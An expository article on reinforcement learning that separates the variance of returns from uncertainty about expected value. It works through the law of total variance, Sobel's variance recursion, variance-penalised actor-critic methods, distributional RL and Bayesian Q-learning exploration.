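# Variance of Returns and Uncertainty About Expected Value in Reinforcement Learning

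## Returns, expected values and two kinds of variance

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Most of its methods rely on predictions of future reward, which can be uncertain for two reasons. The environment may be random, so that the same behaviour earns different totals on different occasions. The agent may also have seen too little of the environment to know the average total. Each source of uncertainty has its own variance, and more data can remove the variance due to limited experience but not the variance due to randomness. Researchers disagree about which variance an agent should estimate and which should make it avoid an action, stop, or ask for help.

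### Basic terms

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward at each step, and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. If the policy is random, π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

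An agent that starts in some state and follows its policy collects rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on. The return is their discounted sum in that one run:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The return is random because two runs from the same state can go differently. Some of the randomness comes from the environment's transitions, and some comes from the agent's choices when the policy is random. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) count both as chance in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

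The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from it under a given policy in a given environment. When the first action is also fixed, the expected return is usually written Q(s, a). A value is a single number, so it doesn't show how much the return varies. For example, an action that always gives a return of 5 has the same value as one that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this point to motivate distributional reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn the whole probability distribution of the return.

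The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. When the reward r(s) depends only on the state, it reads

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′. The value now is the reward now plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands next. With finitely many states this is a set of linear equations, one per state, and an agent that knows P can solve them exactly.

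Usually the agent does not know P. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. The updated distribution is called the posterior. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, use a common version. For each state and action, they count how often each next state followed, and add a small constant to every count to represent beliefs held before any data. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution over the transition probabilities, which narrows as the counts grow. One can draw an environment from this posterior and solve the Bellman equation in it to get a value. The spread of these values over many draws measures how uncertain the agent is about its expected return.

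### Two gambles and the law of total variance

Suppose an agent can play one of two games. In the first, a coin known to be fair pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The second is a machine that either pays 1 on every play or never pays, and the agent, having no evidence either way, gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Given what the agent knows, a single play of either game has an expected payment of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. One play of the machine tells the agent what every later play will pay, but even after a thousand coin tosses, the next toss is as uncertain as the first.

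Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the same contrast by comparing a coin toss with an unfamiliar word. A person who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about the result of a toss. Looking the word up in a dictionary removes the uncertainty about its meaning, but nothing similar is available for the toss.

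The law of total variance separates the two sources. Write M for the unknown environment, distributed according to the agent's posterior. Then

Var(G) = E[Var(G | M)] + Var(E[G | M]).

The average return variance, E[Var(G | M)], is the variance of the return within each possible environment, averaged over the posterior. The value uncertainty, Var(E[G | M]), is the variance of the value across possible environments, weighted by the same posterior. Their sum, Var(G), is the total predictive variance, which measures the spread of returns due to both chance and the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

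The proof starts with the mean of G² within one environment, which equals the variance of G plus the square of its mean. Averaging over environments gives E[G²] = E[Var(G | M)] + E[(E[G | M])²]. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, (E[G])², from both sides gives Var(G) = E[Var(G | M)] + Var(E[G | M]). The proof holds for any distribution with finite variances.

The table below applies the formula to the two games and to a third, which uses a coin whose bias the agent does not know. The agent initially considers every bias equally likely.

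| Game | Average return variance | Value uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Sealed machine, before any play | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Coin of unknown bias, before any toss | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Coin of unknown bias, after 10 heads and 10 tails | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.250 |

As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true environment and the value uncertainty tends to zero. The average return variance tends to the return variance of the true environment, which, as Valdettaro and Faisal note, need not be zero. The average return variance can also rise during learning, as with the coin of unknown bias. Before any toss, the agent allows for heavily biased coins, whose results would be easy to predict, but twenty tosses split evenly between heads and tails make such coins unlikely. The total variance is 0.250 both before the first toss and after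 the twentieth, so comparing only these two totals would not show that the agent had learned anything. In between, the total is lower whenever the numbers of heads and tails are unequal (0.222 after a single toss).

Value uncertainty does not always fall as an agent collects more data. A surprising observation can temporarily increase it. Data also reduces uncertainty about a policy's value only if it is relevant to that policy. An agent that never tries an action can keep collecting observations elsewhere without learning what that action is worth.

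### Internal and parametric variance

Mannor, Simester and colleagues were early to state the distinction explicitly for Markov decision processes, in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (2004). They used "internal variance" for the variance of the return in a fully specified model, and credited a 1982 paper by Matthew Sobel with a formula for it. They used "parametric variance" for the variance in the estimated value that comes from estimating the model on limited data. In their experiment for internal variance, one starts many runs from the same state in a perfectly known model and compares the returns. In their experiment for parametric variance, one estimates the model many times, each time from fresh data, and compares the values computed from it.

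Mannor and colleagues studied the parametric variance. A standard way to evaluate a policy is to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from counts and averages, then solve the Bellman equation as if the estimates were exact. Solving it involves inverting a matrix built from the transition probabilities, so small errors in the probabilities can become large errors in the value, especially when the discount factor is close to 1. Mannor and colleagues expanded the solution as a series in those errors and kept the terms up to second order, which gave them closed-form approximations of the bias and variance of the estimated value. They derived these both in the classical way, treating the data as random and the true model as fixed, and in the Bayesian way, with a posterior over models. The two approaches give almost the same expressions unless the agent has strong prior beliefs.

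Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, extended an earlier analysis of data from a mail-order firm that had to decide, on each mailing date, which customers should receive a catalog. The data covered about 1.72 million customers and more than 160 million transactions. Customers were grouped into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought, and at what average price. The researchers divided the data into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each and estimated the value of the firm's existing mailing policy separately from each part. The full data gave an average value of $28.54 per customer. The 250 estimates had a standard deviation of $0.97, and 95% of them lay between $26.59 and $30.49. Even with hundreds of thousands of observations, the estimates were uncertain enough that a manager comparing two policies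 would need to take the uncertainty into account.

The formulas predicted this spread well. With a discount factor of 0.98, the value from the full data fell within one predicted standard deviation of the estimate 68.8% of the time and within two 95.5% of the time, close to the 68% and 95% that a normal distribution implies. At 0.996 the figures dropped to 63.0% and 92.2%, which the researchers attributed to the higher-order terms that the formulas leave out. These results test the approximation more than the model of the customers, because in 2007 the team sampled single observations, which made the Markov assumption hold by construction. In 2004 they had kept each customer's history intact and found a looser fit, which they attributed to the data not coming from a real Markov process.

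The firm's reason for caring about parametric variance is easy to put in symbols. Suppose n customers behave independently in the same environment. The variance of the average profit per customer is then

E[Var(G | M)] / n + Var(E[G | M]).

Chance variation in outcomes averages out over a million customers, but an error in the estimated model affects the forecast for all of them. Mannor and colleagues contrast this with a single financial portfolio, where the investor receives only one return, so its internal variance also matters. Much of the later disagreement stems from this difference, because an agent that acts once has different reasons to avoid each kind of variance than an agent that acts a million times in the same environment.

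The formulas hold for a policy chosen in advance. When the same data are used to choose the policy and estimate its value, the estimate is too high on average, because optimisation favours actions whose values happen to be overestimated. Choosing the catalog policy from about 1.6 million observations inflated its estimated value by an average of 6.3% of the best policy's value. Evaluating the chosen policy on separate data removes this bias, but the policy may still be worse than the best one.

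### The vocabulary

Later writers have mostly replaced "internal" and "parametric" with "aleatoric" (relating to chance) and "epistemic" (relating to knowledge). Others keep "parametric" and pair it with "intrinsic"; *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) equates intrinsic with aleatoric and parametric with epistemic. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) uses "risk" and "uncertainty" in its title. This pair comes from economics, where Frank Knight used "risk" for chances with known probabilities. The terms are awkward because "risk-averse" in ordinary speech covers wariness of unknown probabilities as well as known ones.

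In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" may refer to noise in the training data, noise in the evaluation data, or the average uncertainty that remains after conditioning on each candidate model. The last of these is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and it can be a poor one. For the coin of unknown bias, the average return variance before any toss is 0.167, but if the coin is in fact fair, the irreducible variance is 0.250. The paper also shows that variance is the natural measure of uncertainty for someone who must name a single number and is penalized by squared error, but a different decision may call for a different measure.

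Return variance is irreducible only relative to a description of the state, and a richer description can turn some of what looked like chance into something the agent could learn. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes that what can be reduced depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two overlapping classes separate completely once the learner measures one more feature. In the catalog data, Mannor and colleagues attribute some of the randomness in customers' purchases to how little the firm knows about each customer. Two customers who share one of the 64 states may differ in ways that a fuller record would reveal.

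Finally, an agent's epistemic uncertainty can be about different things. In machine learning generally, the term usually means uncertainty about the trained model's parameters, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025). In reinforcement learning with neural networks, the natural counterpart is disagreement within an ensemble of networks trained on the same task. This disagreement may approximate a posterior over environments, but it also depends on how the networks were initialized and how training went.

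The simplest way to avoid confusion is to name each quantity by what varies. Return variance is the variance of the return under a given policy in a fixed, known environment. It is also called "aleatoric", "intrinsic" or "internal" variance. Value uncertainty is the variance of the expected return under the agent's posterior, also called "epistemic" or "parametric" variance. An agent with low value uncertainty knows the average return well, but individual returns may still vary widely.

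### Declining, stopping and asking

If an agent must choose and will play only once, the split between the two kinds of variance may make no difference. The coin and the sealed machine offer the same probabilities of the same payments, so even a cautious agent has no reason to prefer one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often use this argument to defend working with a single overall probability. They reply that a real decision-maker can often refuse, delay, or act to reduce its uncertainty. Someone who has looked inside the machine can tell the agent whether to play, but nobody can tell it how the coin will land. So when an agent can consult a person, a question may be well worth asking or useless, even if the total variance is the same.

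High return variance can also be a good reason to hold back. An action with a known one-in-twenty chance of disaster may be worth avoiding, and advice about its average return would not change that. Clements and colleagues accordingly penalize actions with high return variance and use value uncertainty to guide exploration. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) applies the law of total variance to deciding when a treatment program should hand over to a clinician, and it also treats a highly variable environment as a reason for less confidence in the program's policy.

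The dispute is partly about whether an agent should estimate the spread of outcomes, its uncertainty about the expected value, both separately, or only their sum. A recursion called the uncertainty Bellman equation exists for uncertainty about the expected value. The dispute is also about what existing methods measure. Distributional methods aim at the return distribution of the true environment, but *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) shows that the distribution learned partway through training reflects both chance and the agent's lack of knowledge. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) found that the spread after training was a good guide to the safer action in the Atari game Breakout, but in Seaquest, following it was worse than choosing at random in the states where it indicated the most danger.

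## The case for measuring the spread of outcomes

Policies with the same expected return can carry very different risks. Suppose one policy always earns a return of 10, and another earns 20 with 95% probability and −180 with 5% probability. Both have an expected return of 10, but their return variances are 0 and 1,900. More data would not lower the second policy's 5% chance of a large loss.

Variance also limits how likely a bad outcome can be. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that a return falls k or more below its mean is at most σ²/(σ² + k²), where σ² is the variance. The large loss lies 190 below the mean and the variance is 1,900, so the probability of a loss at least that large is at most 1,900/(1,900 + 190²), or exactly 5%. An agent could calculate this limit knowing only the mean and the variance.

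In some tasks, consistency is valuable in itself. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes a factory process that deposits material on a surface. The operator wants to deposit as much as possible but also to keep the variance of the amount small, so that the finished components are alike.

### Sobel's recursion

Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the return variance of each state can be computed from the variances of its successors, much as its value can be computed from their values. An agent therefore does not have to measure the variance of each state separately.

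Suppose the agent is in state s and follows a fixed policy. Let R be the next reward, S′ the next state, and G′ the return from S′ onwards. Then

G = R + γG′.

Write σ²(s) for the return variance of s. The law of total variance, which the previous section applied to an unknown environment, can also split the return by what happens in the first step:

σ²(s) = Var(E[G | R, S′]) + E[Var(G | R, S′)].

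Once R and S′ are known, only G′ is still random. By the Markov property, its distribution depends on S′ and on nothing earlier, so its mean is V(S′) and its variance is σ²(S′). The conditional mean of G is therefore R + γV(S′). The conditional variance is γ²σ²(S′), because adding the known reward R does not change a variance and multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Substituting both gives the return-variance Bellman equation:

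σ²(s) = Var(R + γV(S′)) + γ² E[σ²(S′)].

Sobel's own proof expands the mean of G² instead, and credits Daniel Heyman with pointing out the shorter route.

The first part, Var(R + γV(S′)), is the local term, which measures how much a single step can change the agent's expected return. If the next reward and the value of the next state are both certain, the local term is zero, however noisy the later steps are. The second part adds the variance from those later steps to the variance at the current state.

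A reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ in the return, so noise in that reward has weight γ²ᵏ in the variance. Distant steps therefore count less toward the variance than toward the value. With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100 for the value and about 50 for the variance.

Rewards at different steps are often correlated, but the recursion needs no separate covariance terms because the local term includes the value of the next state. When a transition changes the expected value of many later rewards, the local term includes the whole change, and later local terms measure only the remaining uncertainty.

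An agent that knows the environment can solve the ordinary Bellman equation for the values, then use them to compute every local term. The variances then satisfy a system of linear equations, one per state.

Sobel illustrates this with three states and a discount factor of 0.5. State 1 gives a reward of 10 at every step forever and state 2 gives 1.5, so their values are 20 and 3. In state 3, the agent can act safely or gamble. The safe action gives a reward of 1.5 and leads to state 2, for a certain return of 3. The gamble gives no reward and leads to state 1 with probability 0.2; otherwise the agent stays in state 3 to gamble again. The value of gambling is 10/3, slightly more than the safe return.

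After one gamble, the discounted value of the next state is 10 with probability 0.2 and 5/3 with probability 0.8, which gives a local term of 11.11. State 1 has no variance, so the recursion for state 3 reads

σ² = 11.11 + 0.25 × 0.8 × σ²,

and σ² is 13.89. The standard deviation is about 3.7, more than the mean itself. In 64% of runs, the gamble returns 2.5 or less. An agent that maximizes its expected return will still choose it.

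### Learning the variance from experience

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can learn values by temporal-difference learning. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error,

δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S),

which is the gap between its old prediction and a new one that includes the latest reward. It then moves V(S) a small fraction of the way towards the new prediction. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the target contains the learner's own later prediction. The return variance can be learned in a similar way, either indirectly through the second moment of the return or directly.

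Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, took the indirect route. Let M(s) be the mean of G² from state s. Squaring R + γG′ and averaging gives

M(s) = E[R² + 2γR·V(S′) + γ²M(S′)],

and the variance is M(s) − V(s)². Tamar and colleagues studied tasks that end, without discounting, so γ was 1. They preferred this equation because it is linear in V and M together, whereas the local term in Sobel's recursion contains squares of values. Linearity allowed them to prove that two temporal-difference algorithms converge when each prediction is a weighted sum of features of the state, and to bound the resulting error.

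The variance estimate can be inaccurate because it is the second moment minus the squared value, which may both be large. If a state has a value of 100 and a return variance of 1, its second moment is 10,001. A 0.1% error in the second moment moves the estimated variance to about 11 or −9. Tamar and colleagues added a version of their algorithm that constrains the variance estimate to be positive.

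Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues avoided the subtraction in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018). If the values are exact, δ has a mean of zero, and the average of δ² equals Sobel's local term. A second temporal-difference learner can therefore estimate the variance by treating δ² as its reward and γ² as its discount factor. After each step, it moves σ²(S) towards δ² + γ²σ²(S′).

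They derived this for the λ-return, a training target that mixes observed rewards with the agent's own predictions. With λ = 1 it is the ordinary return. With a smaller λ it usually varies less, and the discount factor for its variance becomes γ²λ².

Sherstan and colleagues compared the direct and second-moment methods in small environments, using a separate table entry for each state. One environment was a chain of four states in which each reward had a mean and variance of 1, and λ was 0.9. The two methods performed about equally well when the values and the variance were learned at the same speed. When the values were learned ten times faster than the variance, the direct estimate rose smoothly to the correct level, while the second-moment estimate first fell well below zero. When the values were learned ten times more slowly, both methods overshot, the second-moment method by more.

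In another test, the researchers added random errors to the values and kept them fixed. The second-moment estimates were closer to the truth on average but much more scattered. The direct estimates tended to be too high but had a lower mean squared error overall. The direct method is simpler and was usually more reliable, but these experiments did not test it with neural networks or very large returns.

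The upward bias arises because, when the values are wrong, the average of δ² includes the square of the average error as well as the noise in the environment. Some of the apparent return variance can therefore come from the agent's own mistakes. Sherstan and colleagues proved that the resulting error in the recursion is small if the errors in the values are small, but those errors may not be small early in training.

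### Choosing a policy with low variance

An agent that wants a high average and a low spread can maximize

E[G] − β Var(G),

where β sets how much expected return the agent would give up to reduce the variance. Tamar and colleagues favour variance-based criteria partly because people seem to understand variance better than the coefficient of an exponential utility function, an older way to express caution.

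Computing the variance of a given policy's return only requires solving linear equations, but finding the best policy under this objective is much harder. Ordinary methods improve a policy by comparing what can follow each action. They rely on the fact that, for expected returns, a plan that is at least as good as another from every state remains at least as good when the agent takes the same first step before starting either plan.

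Sobel showed that variance lacks this property. In the counterexample, the discount factor is 0.5, state 2 gives a reward of 1 at every step, and state 1 gives no reward. Under plan A, the agent moves from state 1 to state 2. Under plan B, it stays in state 1 forever. Both plans are deterministic, so both have zero variance from either state. Now suppose the agent starts in state 1 and first takes a step that leads to state 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it in state 1. The return variance becomes 1/16 if plan A follows and 1/4 if plan B does. The variance is higher with plan B because it leaves a larger gap between the values of the two states, and this gap enters the local term of the preceding step.

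Sobel concluded that one could still run the usual calculations with a penalty on spread, but that they might never stop or might stop at a suboptimal policy. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that Sobel's paper offered no optimization algorithm.

*Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* (Filar, Kallenberg and Lee, 1989) penalizes a different quantity, the variability in the stream of rewards. It describes a policy by its state-action frequencies, the shares of time the policy spends taking each action in each state, and searches over these frequencies with nonlinear programming. In the long-run average case, the mean reward is linear in the frequencies and the variance around it is quadratic, so an optimizer can handle both. The variability of single rewards differs from the variance of the return, however. For example,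 rewards that alternate predictably between 0 and 1 vary from step to step, but their total from a given start is certain.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis studied the variance of the total reward over a fixed number of steps. In one of their examples, the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses whether to take a further reward of 1. Always taking it gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the agent takes it only after receiving 0, the total is always 1 and the variance is zero. For any β above 2, this second plan scores higher on the penalized objective, even though the agent declines the further reward after receiving 1. If the agent applied the same objective again at the second step, when the first reward can no longer change, it would take the further reward. This violates the assumption in ordinary dynamic programming that the best plan remains best once the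 agent has carried out part of it.

The example also shows that the agent may need to remember the reward it has already collected, which is never necessary when it maximizes only the expected total. Choosing at random can also help. Suppose one action has a mean and variance of 0, another has a mean and variance of 1, and the variance must not exceed 1/2. A deterministic agent has to choose the first action, so its expected return is 0. An agent that picks the second action a quarter of the time, and the first otherwise, has an expected return of 0.25 and stays within the limit.

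Mannor and Tsitsiklis then proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean without exceeding a given variance, so no algorithm can always answer in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof uses a problem already known to be NP-hard, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. In the corresponding decision process, half of all runs end immediately with a total of 0. In the other half, the agent passes through one state per number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance can be zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, which is possible only if the numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums.

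Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms for policies that may depend on past rewards, and these are practical as long as the rewards are small whole numbers. For policies that depend only on the time and the current state, the problem is hard even with such rewards. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, a 2025 paper, still found no efficient approach in the existing literature. All these results assume that the agent knows the environment exactly. They are a reason against using return variance as an objective, but an agent can still measure it for any policy it is considering.

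### Penalizing variance during learning

Actor-critic methods avoid the search for a global optimum. The actor represents the policy, and the critic estimates values and is used to improve the policy in small steps. Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, added a second critic that learns the return variance of each state and action from squared temporal-difference errors, as in Sherstan's method. The method learns the values fastest, the variances more slowly, and the policy slowest, so that each part can rely on the ones before it. They proved that the method converges to a locally optimal policy in finite problems where the agent learns from its own current behaviour.

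One objective averages the variance in return that remains once the first action is fixed. It therefore ignores the spread from choosing the first action at random but counts the randomness of later actions. A second version learns from data collected by a different policy and reweights the data to correct for the difference. It estimates the variance of the reweighted return, so its estimate includes noise from the reweighting.

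Jain and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms where reaching the goal gives a reward of 50. Each step in one patch of the grid gives a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, and the other squares give no reward. Crossing the patch doesn't lower the return on average, and an ordinary actor-critic crossed it. The variance-penalized agent learned to go around it and got a similar average return.

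The drawback was greater in simulated robot control, where they compared their method with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the average variances they reported.

| Task | PPO: mean return | PPO: standard deviation | With penalty: mean return | With penalty: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,557 | 400 | 1,373 | 100 |
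| Hopper | 1,944 | 812 | 1,624 | 632 |
| Walker2d | 3,058 | 1,100 | 2,625 | 959 |

In HalfCheetah, the penalty reduced the variance by 93% and the mean return by 12%. In Walker2d, it reduced the variance by 24% and the mean return by 14%. A Walker2d return one standard deviation below the mean is about 1,960 with PPO and 1,670 with the penalty, so the steadier policy would be worse for many purposes.

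In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) object that a second critic requires extra computation and that its errors can distort the actor's updates. Instead of using one, they penalize one of two statistics computed from the agent's training. The first, random scaling, measures how much the learned values have fluctuated around their running average. The second, a bootstrap estimate, is the variance between ten extra tables of values, each trained on a random half of the agent's experience.

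Both statistics describe how unsettled the agent's estimates of the expected return are, not the variance of the returns. Panda and colleagues say that disagreement between the tables reflects epistemic uncertainty. They also note that the size of the random-scaling statistic depends on the learning rate and the length of training, neither of which affects the return variance of a fixed policy. Their convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay below a fixed limit, so it would hold even if the penalty were unrelated to the spread of returns.

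The algorithm also applies the penalty at every later step and adds up the results. Even with an exact estimate of the return variance, it would count the same distant noise many times, so it would not maximize E[G] − β Var(G).

The resulting policies nonetheless had less variable returns. In a grid world with a patch of noisy rewards, random scaling reduced the measured return variance from about 3,000 to about 500 with little change in the mean. Another test used a simulator fitted to 58,240 measurements from a production line for superconducting wire, with added noise that grew near the limits of the controls and after abrupt adjustments. Random scaling reduced the standard deviation of the return from 6.78 to 2.52 and raised the average of the worst 10% of returns from 50.77 to 52.55. But the wire's average critical current, the most it can carry without resistance, fell by 6.3%.

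The bootstrap estimate was less dependable in the wire simulator, where the standard deviation of the return rose from 4.48 to 5.55 at a small penalty. Panda and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's randomness, which came from the process and not from a shortage of data. Random scaling probably worked because noisy rewards also make the learned values fluctuate. Where reward noise and fluctuation in the learned values do not occur together, the penalty could fall on the wrong actions.

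### From the variance to the whole distribution

Variance counts deviations above and below the mean equally. The risky policy at the start of this section earns 20 in most runs and −180 in one out of twenty. Its mirror image earns 0 in most runs and 200 in one out of twenty. Both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1,900, but only the first risks a large loss. To tell them apart, an agent needs to know more about the shape of the distribution.

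Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, based their method on a recursion for the entire distribution. Let Z(s, a) be the random return after taking action a in state s. The distributional Bellman equation states that

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(S′, A′),

where S′ and A′ are the next state and action. To build the distribution for the present, one takes the return distribution of each possible next state and action, shrinks it by γ, shifts it by the reward, and mixes the results according to their probabilities. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation, and taking the variance gives Sobel's recursion for a state and action. The full distribution also gives the probability of falling below any threshold and the CVaR, the average return over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes.

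For a fixed policy, repeating this calculation converges to the correct distribution from any starting guess with finite moments. Bellemare and colleagues measured the distance between two distributions by how far the returns in one must move to match the other. Each repetition shrinks the largest such distance across states and actions to at most γ times its previous value.

This guarantee fails when the agent also tries to find the best policy. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that pays slightly more than 1 or slightly more than −1 with equal probability. The gamble is only barely better on average, so a tiny error in its estimated mean can make the agent prefer the certain return. The predicted distribution one step earlier then changes from two separate peaks to a single value, although its mean hardly changes. Under repeated updates,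 the means still converge to the best achievable values, but the distributions may not converge.

Much of the success of distributional methods is unrelated to caution. Bellemare and colleagues set records on several Atari games with an agent that still chose the action with the highest mean. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes such gains mainly to the richer training signal from learning a whole distribution. A high score therefore does not show that the learned spread is accurate; a later section discusses its accuracy.

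*Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also uses the spread for something other than caution. Earlier methods usually represent the distribution of returns by probabilities on a fixed set of return levels or by a list of quantiles. *Value Flows* uses flow matching, a technique from image generation. A neural network learns to transform random numbers from a normal distribution, step by step, into samples of the return, and is trained to make their distribution satisfy the distributional Bellman equation.

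Value Flows estimates the return variance from how strongly the predicted return responds to a small change in the initial random number, ε. It averages the square of this slope over many values of ε. If the prediction is a straight line, μ + cε, the slope is c and the variance is c², so the estimate is exact. Otherwise the estimate is larger than the true variance, which follows from a standard inequality for normal random variables. The excess can be large when the return distribution has two separate peaks.

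The estimate then determines how much each example counts in training. Examples with widely spread returns get up to twice the weight of the others, because Dong and colleagues expect noisy situations to need finer predictions. The agent still favours actions with high expected returns and is not penalised for variance.

Dong and colleagues tested the method mainly on robot manipulation and navigation tasks, with agents learning from fixed datasets. It matched or beat every alternative in 9 of 11 groups of tasks. On two tasks chosen for closer study, a well-tuned weighting raised the success rate by 60% on average. These results support using return variance as a training aid, but they don't show that it identifies dangerous actions. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with this method.

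### A fixed environment

Sobel's recursion, its extension to whole distributions and the penalties on return variance all concern returns in one fixed environment. Bellemare and colleagues say that their distribution describes the randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. If the agent has only an estimate of the environment, the recursion gives the return variance that would hold if the estimate were correct.

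Suppose that, in Sobel's example, one agent has gambled five times and reached state 1 once, while another has gambled 5,000 times and reached it 1,000 times. Both would estimate the probability of success at 0.2, and both would calculate a return variance of 13.89 from the recursion. After only five attempts, however, the true probability could easily be 0.05 or 0.5, which would make the value of gambling 0.95 or 6.67. The first agent therefore cannot tell whether gambling is better on average than the certain return of 3, and its return variance does not measure this uncertainty.

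## The case for measuring uncertainty about the expected value

The two agents in Sobel's example differ in how well they know the average return from gambling. Suppose both began by considering every success probability equally likely. After one success in five gambles, the first agent's posterior for the value of gambling has a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.9, which leaves a 29% probability that gambling is worse on average than the certain return of 3. After 1,000 successes in 5,000 gambles, the second agent's posterior has a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so that agent can be practically sure that gambling is better on average.

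A few thousand more gambles, or advice from the second agent, would resolve the first agent's uncertainty about the expected value, but the returns would still vary as much from run to run. An agent that can still learn or ask for advice needs to know where new information might change its choice. Measuring its uncertainty about the expected value helps it find out, while measuring the variance of returns alone does not.

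### Choosing what to try

A common rule for exploration adds a margin to each action's estimated average reward and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, and action B gives 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. B's reward has an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.9. If the margin is the standard deviation of the estimated average, it shrinks to 0.9/√n after n tries, and B's total falls to 1 after 81 tries. The agent then settles on A. If the margin is the standard deviation of the reward, B's total stays at 1.8 and the agent chooses B forever. UCB is a near-optimal rule of this kind for problems with a single state. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, note that it would keep choosing the noisiest action if it used return variance in place of value uncertainty.

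*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) builds an agent around the same distinction. Ordinary Q-learning keeps one number for each state and action, an estimate of the expected return if the agent takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. The Bayesian version treats the return from each state and action as normally distributed with an unknown mean and variance, and it keeps and updates a joint probability distribution over the two. The agent's aim is to estimate the mean, so the variance is a nuisance parameter that matters only because it determines how much the agent can learn about the mean from each return.

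To choose an action, the agent calculates what it would gain by learning each action's true expected value. Let m₁ and m₂ be the expected values of the best and second-best actions under its current beliefs. If another action's true expected value q exceeded m₁, the agent would switch to that action and gain q − m₁. If the best action's true expected value q were below m₂, the agent would switch to the second-best action and gain m₂ − q. Otherwise the agent would keep its choice and gain nothing. The value of perfect information about an action is the average of this gain under the agent's beliefs. The agent adds this value to the action's expected value and takes the action with the highest sum.

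Suppose one action is known to be worth 5. A second action gives either a reward of 0 every time or a reward of 8 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The second action's expected value is 4, and the value of perfect information about it is half of 8 − 5, or 1.5. The sum is 5.5, which is more than 5, so the agent tries the second action. If a fair coin toss instead decides between 0 and 8 on each try, a single reward has the same mean and variance as before. But the agent has nothing to learn about the average, so the value of information is zero, the sum is 4, and the agent chooses the first action.

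Dearden and colleagues note that this calculation overestimates the value of exploring, because trying an action once yields one sample, not the true mean. But if an agent can ask someone who knows the true mean, the calculation gives exactly what the answer is worth for a single choice. The agent can compare that value with what it would lose by asking.

"Bayesian Q-Learning" contains an early example of confusing the variance of returns with uncertainty about the expected return. After one step, the agent has seen a reward and a next state but not the rest of the return, so it has to fill in the rest from its beliefs about the next state. The simpler of the paper's two methods, moment updating, treats this as seeing one full return with the mean and spread that those beliefs imply. The agent's uncertainty about the next state then raises its estimate of the return variance, when it should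 make the agent less sure of the mean. As a result, the agent becomes confident too quickly and stops exploring. The second method, mixture updating, computes the posterior for each possible value of the missing return and averages the results. This avoids the mistake but requires numerical integration.

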